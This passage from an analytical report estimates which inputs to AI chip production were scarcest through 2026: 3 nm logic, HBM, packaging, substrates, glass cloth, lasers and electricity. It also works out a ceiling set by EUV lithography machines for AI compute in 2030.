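The largest model in the earlier scaling table has 2.2 trillion parameters and trains on 44 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.8 × 10²⁶ operations. One Rubin running at 40% of its rated training speed would need about 1,300 years, so finishing in 90 days would take about 5,300 of them.

The model would not fit on one chip anyway. For each parameter, training usually stores a precise copy, two running averages that steady the learning, and a gradient, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment. These take about 14 bytes per parameter, or 31 TB in total. A Rubin holds 288 GB, so storing them takes at least 107 Rubins, more than one rack, before counting any working data.

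Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. They give different layers of the model to different groups of chips and split each layer among the chips in a group. They then make many copies of this arrangement, and each copy processes different text. These methods differ enormously in how much data the chips have to exchange.

Chips that share a layer of a model exchange the most data. If a model has 100 layers and eight Rubins share each one, each chip calculates for about 1.2 microseconds per layer for every token. The chips also add up their partial results four times, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back, and each sends about 0.7 MB in total. NVLink's 3 TB per second counts both directions, so a chip can send 1.5 TB per second, and the exchange takes 0.46 microseconds. If the chips do not calculate while they wait, they lose 28% of their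 time. Over the network between racks, which carries 0.2 TB per second each way, the exchange would take 3.4 microseconds and they would lose 74%. Engineers therefore keep the chips that share a layer inside one rack.

The copies exchange data much less often. After each step they average their gradients, so that all of them stay identical. If two racks, or 144 chips, hold one copy, each chip is responsible for about 15 billion gradients, or 31 GB at 16 bits each. The usual method of averaging makes every chip send about twice that amount, 61 GB. The share of time lost is

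waiting share = exchange time / (calculating time + exchange time).

A copy that reads 500,000 tokens per step spends about 3.3 seconds of each step calculating. The table shows results for three network speeds per accelerator: 400 gigabits per second, which was typical of Hopper systems; 800, typical of later Blackwell systems; and 1,600, the speed of Rubin systems.

| Network speed per accelerator | Exchange time | Time lost, 500,000 tokens per copy | Time lost, 250,000 tokens per copy |
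|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 1.22 s | 27% | 43% |
| 800 Gb/s | 0.61 s | 16% | 27% |
| 1,600 Gb/s | 0.31 s | 9% | 16% |

The last column shows the effect of doubling the number of chips without increasing the amount of text processed per step. Each copy of the model then processes half as much text but exchanges just as many gradients. On Rubin's network, doubling the chips makes training only 1.84 times as fast.

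Real systems do better than the table suggests because they start sending some gradients while still calculating others, but they can also do worse because every copy has to wait for the slowest link. Either way, more bandwidth reduces the number of chips needed for the same work. Going from 800 to 1,600 gigabits per second raises useful work by about 8.5% in the first case, which in a gigawatt data centre with 350,000 Rubins is equivalent to adding about 30,000 accelerators.

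### Copper, switches and light

Nvidia links the accelerators inside a rack with copper cables, which are cheap and use little power. Copper loses more of the signal at higher data rates, and at current speeds the cables work over only a metre or two. This is one reason Nvidia packs 72 accelerators into a single rack.

Longer links use optical fibre with a transceiver at each end. The transceiver is a finger-sized module that plugs into a switch or server. A laser supplies the light, a modulator switches it to represent data, and a detector turns incoming light back into electrical signals. A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the electrical signal, which deteriorates as it crosses the circuit board.

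In a network with two layers of switches, the data from each accelerator crosses two fibre links, which takes four of these modules. A one-gigawatt site of Rubin accelerators would then need 1.4 million modules. If each draws 25 W, they use 35 MW, or 3.5% of the site's power, not counting the switches. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 18 modules per chip.

TSMC's way to cut this power is COUPE, which stacks an electronic chip on an optical one to make a tiny transceiver. A designer can put the transceiver in the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels millimetres instead of crossing a board and needs less power and less correction. The lasers usually stay outside the package because they wear out faster in the heat. Wei said in July that TSMC had begun production and that he expected COUPE to become fairly important within a few years.

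Links also depend on leading-edge manufacturing. Besides the NVLink switch, Chiam and colleagues list Nvidia's Spectrum-6 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches among the chips made at 3 nm, and they expect 3 nm DSPs to come into use with Rubin's networks. They estimate that accelerators, host CPUs and networking together take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. A shortage of 3 nm wafers could therefore delay the network as well as the accelerators.

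The network between racks needs few wafers. If a DSP measures 100 square millimetres, about 640 fit on a wafer, and the DSPs for 1.4 million modules take 2,200 wafers. The switches add perhaps another 500. Together that is about 5% of the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin, not counting the switches inside each rack. Since a faster network can be worth 8.5% more accelerators, designers have good reason to use wafers on it.

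### Film, glass cloth, lasers and power chips

A substrate is a stack of thin copper wiring layers with an insulating film between them. Manufacturers laminate a sheet of film onto the previous layer, drill tiny holes in it with a laser, plate the next copper layer on top and repeat. Nearly all of this film is ABF, made by the Japanese company Ajinomoto. A 120 mm package with 20 layers takes 0.29 square metres of film, more than twice as much as an 80 mm package with the same number of layers.

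Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), a digest of trade reports drafted with AI assistance, reports that supply of these substrates is so tight that memory and AI companies are signing multi-year contracts. This is evidence that finished substrates are in short supply, but not that the film is, and the Nvidia agreement with Kinsus described earlier also concerns substrate factories. A new film supplier would start slowly in any case, because substrate makers tune their lamination and drilling to one film and would have to repeat the reliability tests for every package that switched.

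There is more direct evidence of a shortage of the glass cloth that is soaked in resin to make a substrate's core. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each °C of warming, and an ordinary substrate by about 15. When a nine-reticle package cools by 200°C after soldering, the substrate shrinks about 0.11 mm more than the silicon between the centre and the edge. That is roughly the width of a solder bump, and enough to bend the package and crack joints. T-glass, the best grade of low-expansion cloth, expands by only 2.8 parts per million per °C and keeps the substrate's size nearly constant.

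According to Borecraft, Nittobo of Japan is effectively the only company qualified to supply that grade. Taiwanese substrate makers expected to be 10% to 20% short of T-glass in 2026, and more than 40% short of high-end glass cloth in the second half of that year. Nittobo's new capacity was due at the end of 2026, with shipments in 2027.

The 40% gap does not seem to have cut accelerator production by as much, since Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month in December. This is most likely because AI companies got the cloth while makers of phones, PCs and cheaper chips went without. The cloth is a tiny part of the cost of an accelerator, so Nvidia could pay several times the normal price with little effect on its total costs. The shortage would limit accelerator production once few other buyers were left to outbid, as with 3 nm wafers.

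The lasers in optical modules are chips made of indium phosphide, which, unlike silicon, can emit light at the wavelengths optical fibre carries best. Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom and a few Japanese firms make most of them, on wafers much smaller than those used for logic. The evidence of a shortage is weaker than for glass. On TSMC's October call, the Citi analyst Laura Chen mentioned in a question that networking lasers were in fairly tight supply, but her remark doesn't indicate how large the gap is.

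New laser suppliers take months to qualify, because customers normally require ageing tests that run for thousands of hours, and 5,000 hours is about seven months. Designers can instead reduce the number of lasers they need. In one common design, a 1.6-terabit module has a separate laser for each of its eight channels, so a gigawatt of Rubin would need about 11 million. In another, a stronger laser feeds several channels through a silicon optical chip. If each laser feeds four channels, the total falls to under 3 million. Optics built into the package also share lasers between channels, so using them shifts demand to the stronger kind.

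Power-management chips convert the electricity reaching a circuit board to the voltage that logic dies need, which is under one volt. A B300 draws 1.1 kW, so they have to deliver well over 1,000 amperes to it. Wei said in July that these chips were the most important shortage at mature nodes, and he named the 90 nm and 0.18-micron generations, which are more than 20 years old. Sensors for data centres were also in short supply, while demand for most other chips from old nodes was fairly weak. In 2026, AI companies therefore had trouble getting some chips made at old nodes as well as leading-edge ones.

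### Which shortages could last for years

All of these parts are cheap next to an accelerator, and buyers can easily afford to pay for new factories, so the important difference between them is how long a shortage could last. A part can hold AI back for years only if new capacity takes years to build and, in the meantime, designers can neither avoid the part nor take supply from other buyers.

Power chips and test machines do not meet this criterion. Weak consumer demand has left chipmakers with spare capacity on old lines, and they can switch some of these lines to power chips, although power chips need their own process and customers have to approve them. Ordinary circuit boards probably don't meet it either. Borecraft puts their lead times at more than 20 weeks, which is long enough to disrupt a quarter but not a whole year. Lasers are harder to classify. Testing alone takes most of a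 year and few companies make them, but a design change can cut the number needed by three-quarters.

TSMC has shown that it can raise packaging capacity by two-thirds in a year, so no single shortage should last much longer than that. But packages keep getting larger, which uses up part of the new capacity. Packaging could stay scarce for years even if every expansion arrives on time. EMIB-T would ease this but increase demand for large, finely wired substrates.

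Substrates and the glass cloth inside them are therefore the most likely to cause a long delay. Kinsus will not complete the 3.5-fold expansion for Nvidia described earlier until the third quarter of 2028. If Nvidia's output of packages grows 1.6-fold a year, as the number of chips in the largest AI supercomputers has, it will be making 2.4 times as many by that date as it does today. The expansion would then allow each package to use about one and a half times as much substrate as now. Increasing the package size from five reticles to nine could require more than that.

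## Which input has been scarcest since 2023

Packaging, memory, logic and glass cloth have all run short since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the rush for AI chips. The scarcity premise is that advanced logic is the scarcest of them. For 2024 and 2025, the best test of this is Epoch AI's estimate of how much of the world's logic, HBM and packaging went into AI chips. For 2026, most of the evidence comes from companies that sell one of the scarce inputs. Electricity has also become a candidate for the scarcest.

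### How Epoch AI counts the parts

Chip designers do not publish how many wafers or memory stacks they use, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales at the four largest: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It divides revenue by average prices to estimate the number of chips of each type, then adds an allowance for the finished and half-finished chips that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock. Next it works out what those chips needed. For logic,

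logic wafers = chips / (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield),

and the formulas for packaging and memory have a similar form.

Suppose a designer makes a million accelerators of about Blackwell's size. Each has two logic dies, and 64 such dies fit on a wafer. If 70% of the dies and 90% of the packages work, the million chips take about 50,000 logic wafers and, at 17 packages per wafer, about 65,000 packaging wafers. Each chip needs 192 GB of HBM. At $14 a gigabyte, the HBM for all the chips costs about $3 billion, including memory lost in failed packages.

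| Part | Needed for a million accelerators | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 nm and 5 nm | 50,000 | 3.8 million | 1.3% |
| CoWoS wafers | 65,000 | 640,000 | 10% |
| HBM | $3.0 billion | $35 billion | 8.5% |

The shares differ so much because phones, PCs and servers use the same kinds of logic wafer, while little besides AI chips uses HBM or CoWoS.

Epoch AI estimates supply differently for each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price. For example, $8 billion of 3 nm revenue in the last quarter of 2025, at $20,000 per wafer, implies 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then scales the result up because TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced wafers. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimates of the market, which are $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it uses analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity. The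 CoWoS figure measures capacity, but the logic and HBM figures measure sales, and a large share of sales does not show whether suppliers could have made more.

Chip sales also lag production. In its annual study for 2025, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC made the logic about 16 weeks before a chip shipped and packaged it about eight weeks before. It therefore compared 2025 chips with logic wafers made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

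Few of these numbers are certain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and a most likely value. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from every range, calculates the shares, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results. Because the simulation picks each value independently, the intervals do not account for correlated errors, such as analysts overstating both yields and packaging capacity.

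These steps produced the annual shares quoted earlier: over 90% of HBM and CoWoS supply, but only about 12% of advanced logic.

### Why later figures are lower

In May 2026 Epoch AI replaced the annual study with a quarterly explorer, which puts the four designers' share of CoWoS at 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded, and their share of logic at about 11%. These shares differ from the study's mostly because the explorer divides by different supply figures, and the designers did not buy less.

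| | Annual study | Quarterly explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between making the logic and selling the chip | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Supply of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 3.2 to 3.5 million | 3.8 million |
| Supply of CoWoS wafers | 580,000 to 625,000 | about 640,000 |
| Supply of HBM | $31.6 billion | $35 billion |
| Four designers' share of logic | 12% | 10 to 11% |
| Four designers' share of CoWoS | over 90% | 87% |
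| Four designers' share of HBM | over 90% | about 90% |

The 12% figure compares the chips of 2025 with wafers made 16 weeks earlier, when TSMC produced fewer. It represents about 400,000 wafers, or 10.5% of the 3.8 million in the explorer. The 87% for CoWoS is an average over 2025. The share was 99% in the first quarter and between 83% and 86% afterwards, which is where "80 to 85%" comes from.

Epoch AI also changed how it treats unsold chips. The annual study assumed that half of Nvidia's unfinished stock had reached packaging, while the explorer assumes 70%. The explorer also counts 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20 chips that export rules made unsaleable, and about 700,000 H200s that were waiting for permission to go to China. Those chips used wafers and memory but did not appear in sales.

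Epoch AI does not track Meta, Microsoft or Huawei, so part of the supply that it labels "other" also went into AI chips. It has no stock figures for Google and Amazon, and it considers its annual totals more reliable than any single quarter. Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's 2024 use of CoWoS at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and TrendForce put Nvidia's 2025 share of HBM at 68%, compared with 69%. But Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from the same small group of analysts, which makes this agreement weaker evidence.

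### What the parts cost

The same model gives the four designers' spending on components.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6× | 60% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1× | 16% |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3× | 13% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9× | 10% |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 2.4× | |

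HBM's quarterly share probably rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Epoch AI's ranges for the two periods, 48 to 56% and 60 to 67%, don't overlap, though they reflect only uncertainty about the cost of HBM. Logic's share stayed at 13 to 14%.

A price increase matters more for inputs that make up a larger share of an accelerator's component cost. Doubling memory prices would raise that cost by about 60%, while doubling TSMC's wafer prices would raise it by 13%. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC planned to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. A 15% increase would add about 2% to the component cost, so it is unlikely to have reduced orders.

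Cost shares do not show which part is scarcest. The packaging shortage was at its worst around the end of 2024, yet packaging accounted for less than a fifth of spending, and its share was falling. Epoch AI also assumes a fixed price for each type of wafer and each generation of HBM, so its estimates would not reflect price increases caused by shortages of either.

Profits are also an unreliable measure of scarcity. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter of 2026 and TSMC's was about 59%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that memory is scarcer than logic. Wei told analysts in July that he would not suddenly multiply TSMC's prices by four or five, because customers could not survive it (TSMC). TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter as it shipped more 2 nm chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

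### From packaging to memory

Packaging ran short first. At the end of 2023, after a year of rapidly rising demand, TSMC could process only 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. It more than doubled this capacity during 2024, but the four designers still used 98% of it in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Wei repeatedly described CoWoS as "sold out through 2025 and into 2026". The 99% is approximate, because in many of the simulation's runs the designers used more packaging than existed, but any figure close to it means TSMC had almost no spare capacity.

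As TSMC's expansion eased the packaging shortage in 2025, memory tightened, partly because of a change in who could buy it. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers bought about $4.9 billion of a $7.5 billion HBM market. Much of the rest went into the Chinese stockpile described earlier, with Samsung alone shipping about 7 million stacks to China in December. In the next quarter, the designers bought about $5.6 billion of a $6.5 billion market. Their purchases grew by only 15%, but their share rose from 64% to about 85%, mostly because the market lost Chinese buyers and shrank.

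The later rise came from the designers themselves. Nvidia's B300 carries 3.6 times as much HBM as the H100, and Nvidia's spending on HBM almost tripled in a year while the market doubled. The four designers' share reached 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. SK Hynix and Micron had sold their whole output for the year, which is evidence of limited capacity that sales figures alone don't provide.

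Nvidia's accounts are also consistent with a memory shortage. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. If Epoch AI is right that about three-quarters of Nvidia's inventory was for AI chips and that half of the raw materials for those chips were HBM, the company had about $1.4 billion of unused HBM, a little over two weeks' supply at its late-2025 rate of use. If it had been short of logic dies or packaging instead, it would probably have built up more HBM.

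In 2024 and 2025, AI companies used only about a tenth of the output of TSMC's advanced lines. The lines were busy, but AI companies could take more of the output from other buyers, so leading-edge manufacturing capacity was not scarce for them.

### The 3 nm shortage of 2026

In 2025 most accelerators still used 5 nm-family logic. During 2026 nearly every designer moved to TSMC's 3 nm family: Nvidia with Rubin, Google with its seventh- and eighth-generation TPUs, Amazon with Trainium3, and Meta, in smaller numbers, with its own chip. AMD had already moved. TSMC had built its 3 nm lines mainly for phones and PCs, and its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, though the AI boom began in late 2022. Chiam and colleagues expected the lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

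Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Comparing these shares with Epoch AI's 12% exaggerates how fast AI's use of logic wafers grew, because Epoch AI counts only accelerators, as a share of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers combined, while Chiam and colleagues add host CPUs and network chips and leave out 5 nm. TechNode put TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2 million a year. Sixty per cent of that is 1.2 million wafers, about three times the 400,000 that the four designers' accelerators used in 2025.

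AI chip buyers have fewer phone wafers left to bid for, so extra logic for AI has to come mainly from new capacity. TSMC raised its 3 nm output by roughly a quarter to a third in half a year, from about 130,000 wafers a month in late 2025 to the level TechNode reports, and customers still wanted more.

On its October call, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44%. The 3 nm family brought in 33% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, up from 30% in the second, and 2 nm brought in 8%, up from 3%, according to the transcript 张 published. Wei added a fourth new 3 nm fab to the three he had already announced.

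| New 3 nm fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC's plan to build four fabs for a node that has been in production since 2023 is better evidence of a shortage than Wei's statements about demand, because TSMC would lose money on these expensive fabs if its customers had exaggerated their needs. As Wei told the analysts, TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node once the node has reached its target.

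Reports of the same TSMC call differ on how long the shortage will last. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after allowing for its customers' finances and access to electricity. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that chief executive C.C. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still very large. Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded. He may have meant that 2027 looks tighter on present orders but that he doesn't trust any forecast, including his own.

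TSMC made these statements when investors doubted that AI companies could pay for their plans, and Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of the call. Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice-president, said later, on 23 November, that the company's advanced capacity was still short of demand (DIGITIMES, *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求*, 2026). He was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to steady confidence in the economy. An executive who wanted to calm shareholders would have said the same even if the shortage were much smaller. A shortage also helps TSMC in negotiations, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly explicit about its bargaining power.

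TSMC also has a reason to play down the shortage, because customers who cannot get wafers may take their designs to Samsung or Intel. In June Wei told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). SemiAnalysis, which employs Chiam and colleagues, gains less from naming one particular input, because it sells research on foundries, memory and accelerators, and any shortage makes that research more valuable.

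### Electricity and buildings

Apart from chips themselves, the main candidate for the scarcest input is places to run them. A large data centre needs a connection to the high-voltage grid, and the utility first has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, it has to build more, which requires large transformers that are made to order. To avoid the wait, developers can generate their own electricity, usually with gas turbines, but few companies make big turbines and those companies are booked years ahead. The site also needs a building, cooling equipment and enough electricians. Epoch AI's study covers inputs only up to the finished accelerator, so it cannot show whether any of these were in short supply.

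Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that his problem was not the supply of chips, and that he had some in inventory that he could not plug in because he lacked the buildings for them. Chiam and colleagues also list data-centre power among the constraints of the years before 2026, when the silicon shortage became the main constraint.

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Sean (2026) notes in a newsletter article, *TSMC's record October*, that chip and server makers are paid when they ship, while buyers earn nothing until their data centers have power, which is arriving late. TSMC's October sales were NT$586.9 billion, up 59.7% from a year earlier, and they would have been just as high if a third of the chips had gone into a warehouse. Sean does not estimate how many chips are waiting for power, but the accounting point is sound and limits what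 sales by TSMC or Nvidia can prove. Nvidia's stock of finished chips would not reveal the problem either, because a chip waiting for electricity usually belongs to a cloud company or a server maker.

The new chips' demand for electricity is a better reason to worry. By Patel's figure, a gigawatt of Rubin takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. If AI's other 3 nm chips use about as much power per wafer, the 1.2 million wafers for 2026 will need roughly 20 GW. All the AI chips in the world drew perhaps 18 GW at the end of 2025, if other companies used as much power per unit of compute as OpenAI did. Data-centre builders would have to add as much capacity in about a year as the whole industry already had, plus more for Blackwell chips, which use 5 nm wafers. Much of that demand has not arrived yet. Logic dies leave the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and racks take time to assemble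 and install, so the wafers of late 2026 will need electricity in 2027.

There is also good evidence that data centres are waiting for chips. In January 2026 an analyst asked Wei how TSMC allowed for electricity shortages. Wei said he had put the question to cloud companies, who told him that they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (TSMC (2026)). He had also looked at the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no problem. (He was more worried about electricity in Taiwan, which TSMC needs for its own fabs.)

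Neither half of the cloud companies' answer is fully convincing. Five or six years before January 2026 was 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Nobody was then planning for the amount of compute that companies bought in 2026, so the cloud companies must have found much of the power later. Customers who want more wafers also have good reason to tell TSMC that wafers are the problem. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft said nearly the opposite in public. Wei knows that his customers talk up their needs. In July he said he believed each of them, but that "all the truth together is not a truth".

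TSMC therefore began tracking the progress of AI data centres itself, down to the buildings and racks, which Wei said in July was meant to keep its chips from ending up in inventory. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites, and Wei described the results as good. These inspections are better evidence than customers' promises, and TSMC would lose more than most companies by getting this wrong, because its new capacity takes years to pay for itself. However, outsiders cannot check the inspections, and TSMC has not published a count of delayed sites.

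The behaviour of chip owners also suggests that chips have been scarcer than power. An H100 server uses more than a kilowatt for each chip, and Blackwell does nearly twice as much work with the same electricity. If operators had plenty of new chips but too little power, they would replace their H100s and other Hopper chips, and Hopper rents would fall, but those rents were still rising in March 2026. However, Blackwell racks need liquid cooling that many older halls lack, so some operators may have kept their Hoppers because they could not install anything better.

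Buyers willing to pay a high price can also get electricity more easily than wafers. A gigawatt of Rubin hardware costs about $50 billion, and if the equipment lasts five years, each month of delay wastes more than $800 million. An owner facing that loss can afford to rent mobile turbines or batteries. xAI ran its first Memphis data centre partly on mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Turbine makers, transformer makers and utilities benefit when investors believe that power is the limit, so their warnings deserve as much caution as TSMC's.

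### The tightest input in December 2026

Across the industry, chips are probably scarcer than electricity at the end of 2026. Some companies have accelerators they have nowhere to install, but TSMC's site inspections, its extra fabs and the rental prices of old chips suggest that most data centres would take more chips if they could get them.

Among the parts of the chip, the differences in scarcity are smaller. Both 3 nm wafers and packaging limited accelerator output at some point in 2026. According to Chen, both were still short in September, with Nvidia and Apple holding most of the capacity and Amazon getting more 3 nm wafers for its own chips. Memory makers have sold most of what they can produce.

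The best single answer is 3 nm logic, because designers can get around the other shortages faster. Nvidia accepted slower HBM4 for Rubin, which presumably let it use stacks that would have failed at the original speed, and packaging work can go to Amkor, ASE or Intel. Wei estimated in January that a designer leaving TSMC's 3 nm process needs two to three years to learn another company's process and design for it, then another one or two to reach volume production. He has an interest in making the move sound hard, but although Samsung has won some Tesla chips and a place in Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, that work does not replace the dies in Rubin.

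At present, 3 nm wafers are only slightly scarcer than memory. More of them would probably mean more accelerators, but fewer than the wafers alone would allow, because HBM and packaging would soon run out too. The scarcest input could change again in 2027. TSMC's first new 3 nm fab is due in the first half of that year, phone makers are moving to 2 nm, and about 20 GW of chips from 2026 will need electricity in the same months.

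## How many chips lithography machines allow by 2030

The input that limits AI chip output has changed about once a year since 2023, and suppliers eased most of the shortages within a year or two. The strongest long-run version of the claim that AI progress depends on advanced chips extends this pattern. If companies can end the other shortages quickly by paying for new factories, the input that takes longest to expand will be the last limit on AI compute. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Dwarkesh that this input is the EUV lithography machine, and that by 2028 or 2029 the number of these machines will determine how many AI chips the world can make.

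Patel bases his argument on construction times. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, and packaging lines are simple compared with fabs, which take two to three years to build. The companies that supply parts for EUV machines expand even more slowly. AI companies used to get extra wafers by taking them from phone and PC makers, but Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so that source is running out.

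### How an EUV machine prints a layer

A fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. The lithography machine then reflects light off a mask onto the wafer. The mask works like a stencil for one layer of the chip. Other machines then remove or add material according to the pattern. Patel attributes about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip to lithography.

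The machine makes light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm by dropping tiny beads of tin and hitting each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the bead into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It prints one reticle at a time, with the mask and the wafer accelerating in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and repeats this dozens of times to cover the wafer. One complete exposure of a wafer is called a pass.

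A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, of which about 20 use EUV. Memory makers use EUV for only a few layers of their newest DRAM. But an AI data centre needs about three times as many memory wafers as logic wafers, so memory still takes up much of the machines' time.

### Why ASML's output grows slowly

ASML assembles each EUV machine from four main parts. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, another plant in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the most important optics. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18 mirrors, so 70 machines a year need about 1,260 mirrors and 110 would need nearly 2,000. Each mirror has many extremely thin coatings, and a small flaw in a coating or in the mirror's curve spoils the image. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer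 than a thousand people doing this work, and it cannot train new ones quickly.

Thousands of smaller suppliers serve these companies. After building and testing a machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it again, which takes many months.

Patel attributes the limit to suppliers' caution as well as technical difficulty. Earlier booms ended in losses for chip suppliers, so each company in the chain tends to plan for slightly less than its customer wants. These cuts add up as an AI lab's forecast passes through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to Zeiss, which ends up planning for much less growth than the lab expects. A limit caused by caution could loosen faster than a purely technical one, because suppliers can start expanding once they expect more demand.

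### From a gigawatt to three and a half machines

Patel calculates how many lithography machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of Rubin data centre. He gives the number of wafers, 20 passes for each 3 nm wafer, and a total of roughly 2 million passes. The table's figure of about 20 passes for each 5 nm wafer is an assumption and is probably a little high. The table assigns the remaining passes to memory.

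| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | about 20 | 0.12 million |
| Memory | 170,000 | about 4.6 | 0.78 million |
| All | 231,000 | | 2.0 million |

Memory therefore accounts for almost two-fifths of the EUV work. An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

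75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes.

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half.

He then estimates the number of machines in 2030. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 in early 2026. ASML could make about 70 that year and 80 the next, and Patel expected a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. If output rises steadily, ASML would add about 430 machines in five years, for a total of about 700. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, those machines could make 200 GW of AI chips a year.

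Patel used this figure to judge whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could reach his goal of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. He considered it feasible because 52 GW a year is about a quarter of the ceiling. But he expects Anthropic and Google to want similar amounts, and Elon Musk has talked of 100 GW a year in space. Together, these amounts come to more than 250 GW a year.

ASML will deliver some of the 700 machines during 2030, and those will make few chips that year because fabs need time to start volume production after tools arrive. For example, according to 张, TSMC was installing tools at its second Arizona fab in October 2026 and expected volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. Only the 600 or so machines delivered by the end of 2029 are likely to contribute much in 2030, which lowers the ceiling to about 177 GW.

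### How far the ceiling moves

Each row of the next table changes one of Patel's assumptions, except the last, which combines three changes. The first row gives 207 GW because it uses an unrounded number of machines per gigawatt.

| Assumption | Passes available to AI per year | Passes per gigawatt | Ceiling per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 414 million | 2.0 million | 207 GW |
| 600 machines instead of 700 | 355 million | 2.0 million | 177 GW |
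| AI gets half of the passes | 207 million | 2.0 million | 103 GW |
| AI gets 30% of the passes | 124 million | 2.0 million | 62 GW |
| 25 passes per 3 nm wafer instead of 20 | 414 million | 2.3 million | 182 GW |
| Twice as much HBM per gigawatt | 414 million | 2.5 million | 168 GW |
| Memory makers use no EUV | 414 million | 1.2 million | 339 GW |
| 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 552 million | 2.0 million | 276 GW |
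| Chips draw 30% less power | 414 million | 2.9 million | 145 GW |
| 600 machines, AI gets half, twice as much HBM | 177 million | 2.5 million | 72 GW |

The estimate depends most on AI's share of the EUV machines. Patel's 200 GW assumes that every EUV machine in the world is used for AI, which he says will not happen. AI's present share is probably about a quarter. The 3 nm wafers used for AI in 2026 are enough for roughly 20 GW, which requires 40 million EUV passes, or 23% of what 300 machines can do.

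Newer logic nodes tend to use more EUV layers, and memory per accelerator is rising, so the number of EUV passes per gigawatt will probably increase. Chipmakers can partly offset this. If all memory makers avoided EUV, as Micron did for its first HBM4, the ceiling would rise by almost two-thirds, to 339 GW. This is an extreme case, because they would need more process steps and more cleanroom space, which they also lack. Still, EUV machines are not an absolute limit. Chipmakers could also make logic at 7 nm without EUV, though this would cost more.

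Faster machines are a more likely source of extra capacity. ASML is raising the power of its light source from about 500 watts towards 1,000, which shortens each exposure. Hourly output will rise proportionally less than power, because the machine also spends time moving and aligning the wafer. Owners can upgrade some existing machines, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026) reports strong demand for such upgrades.

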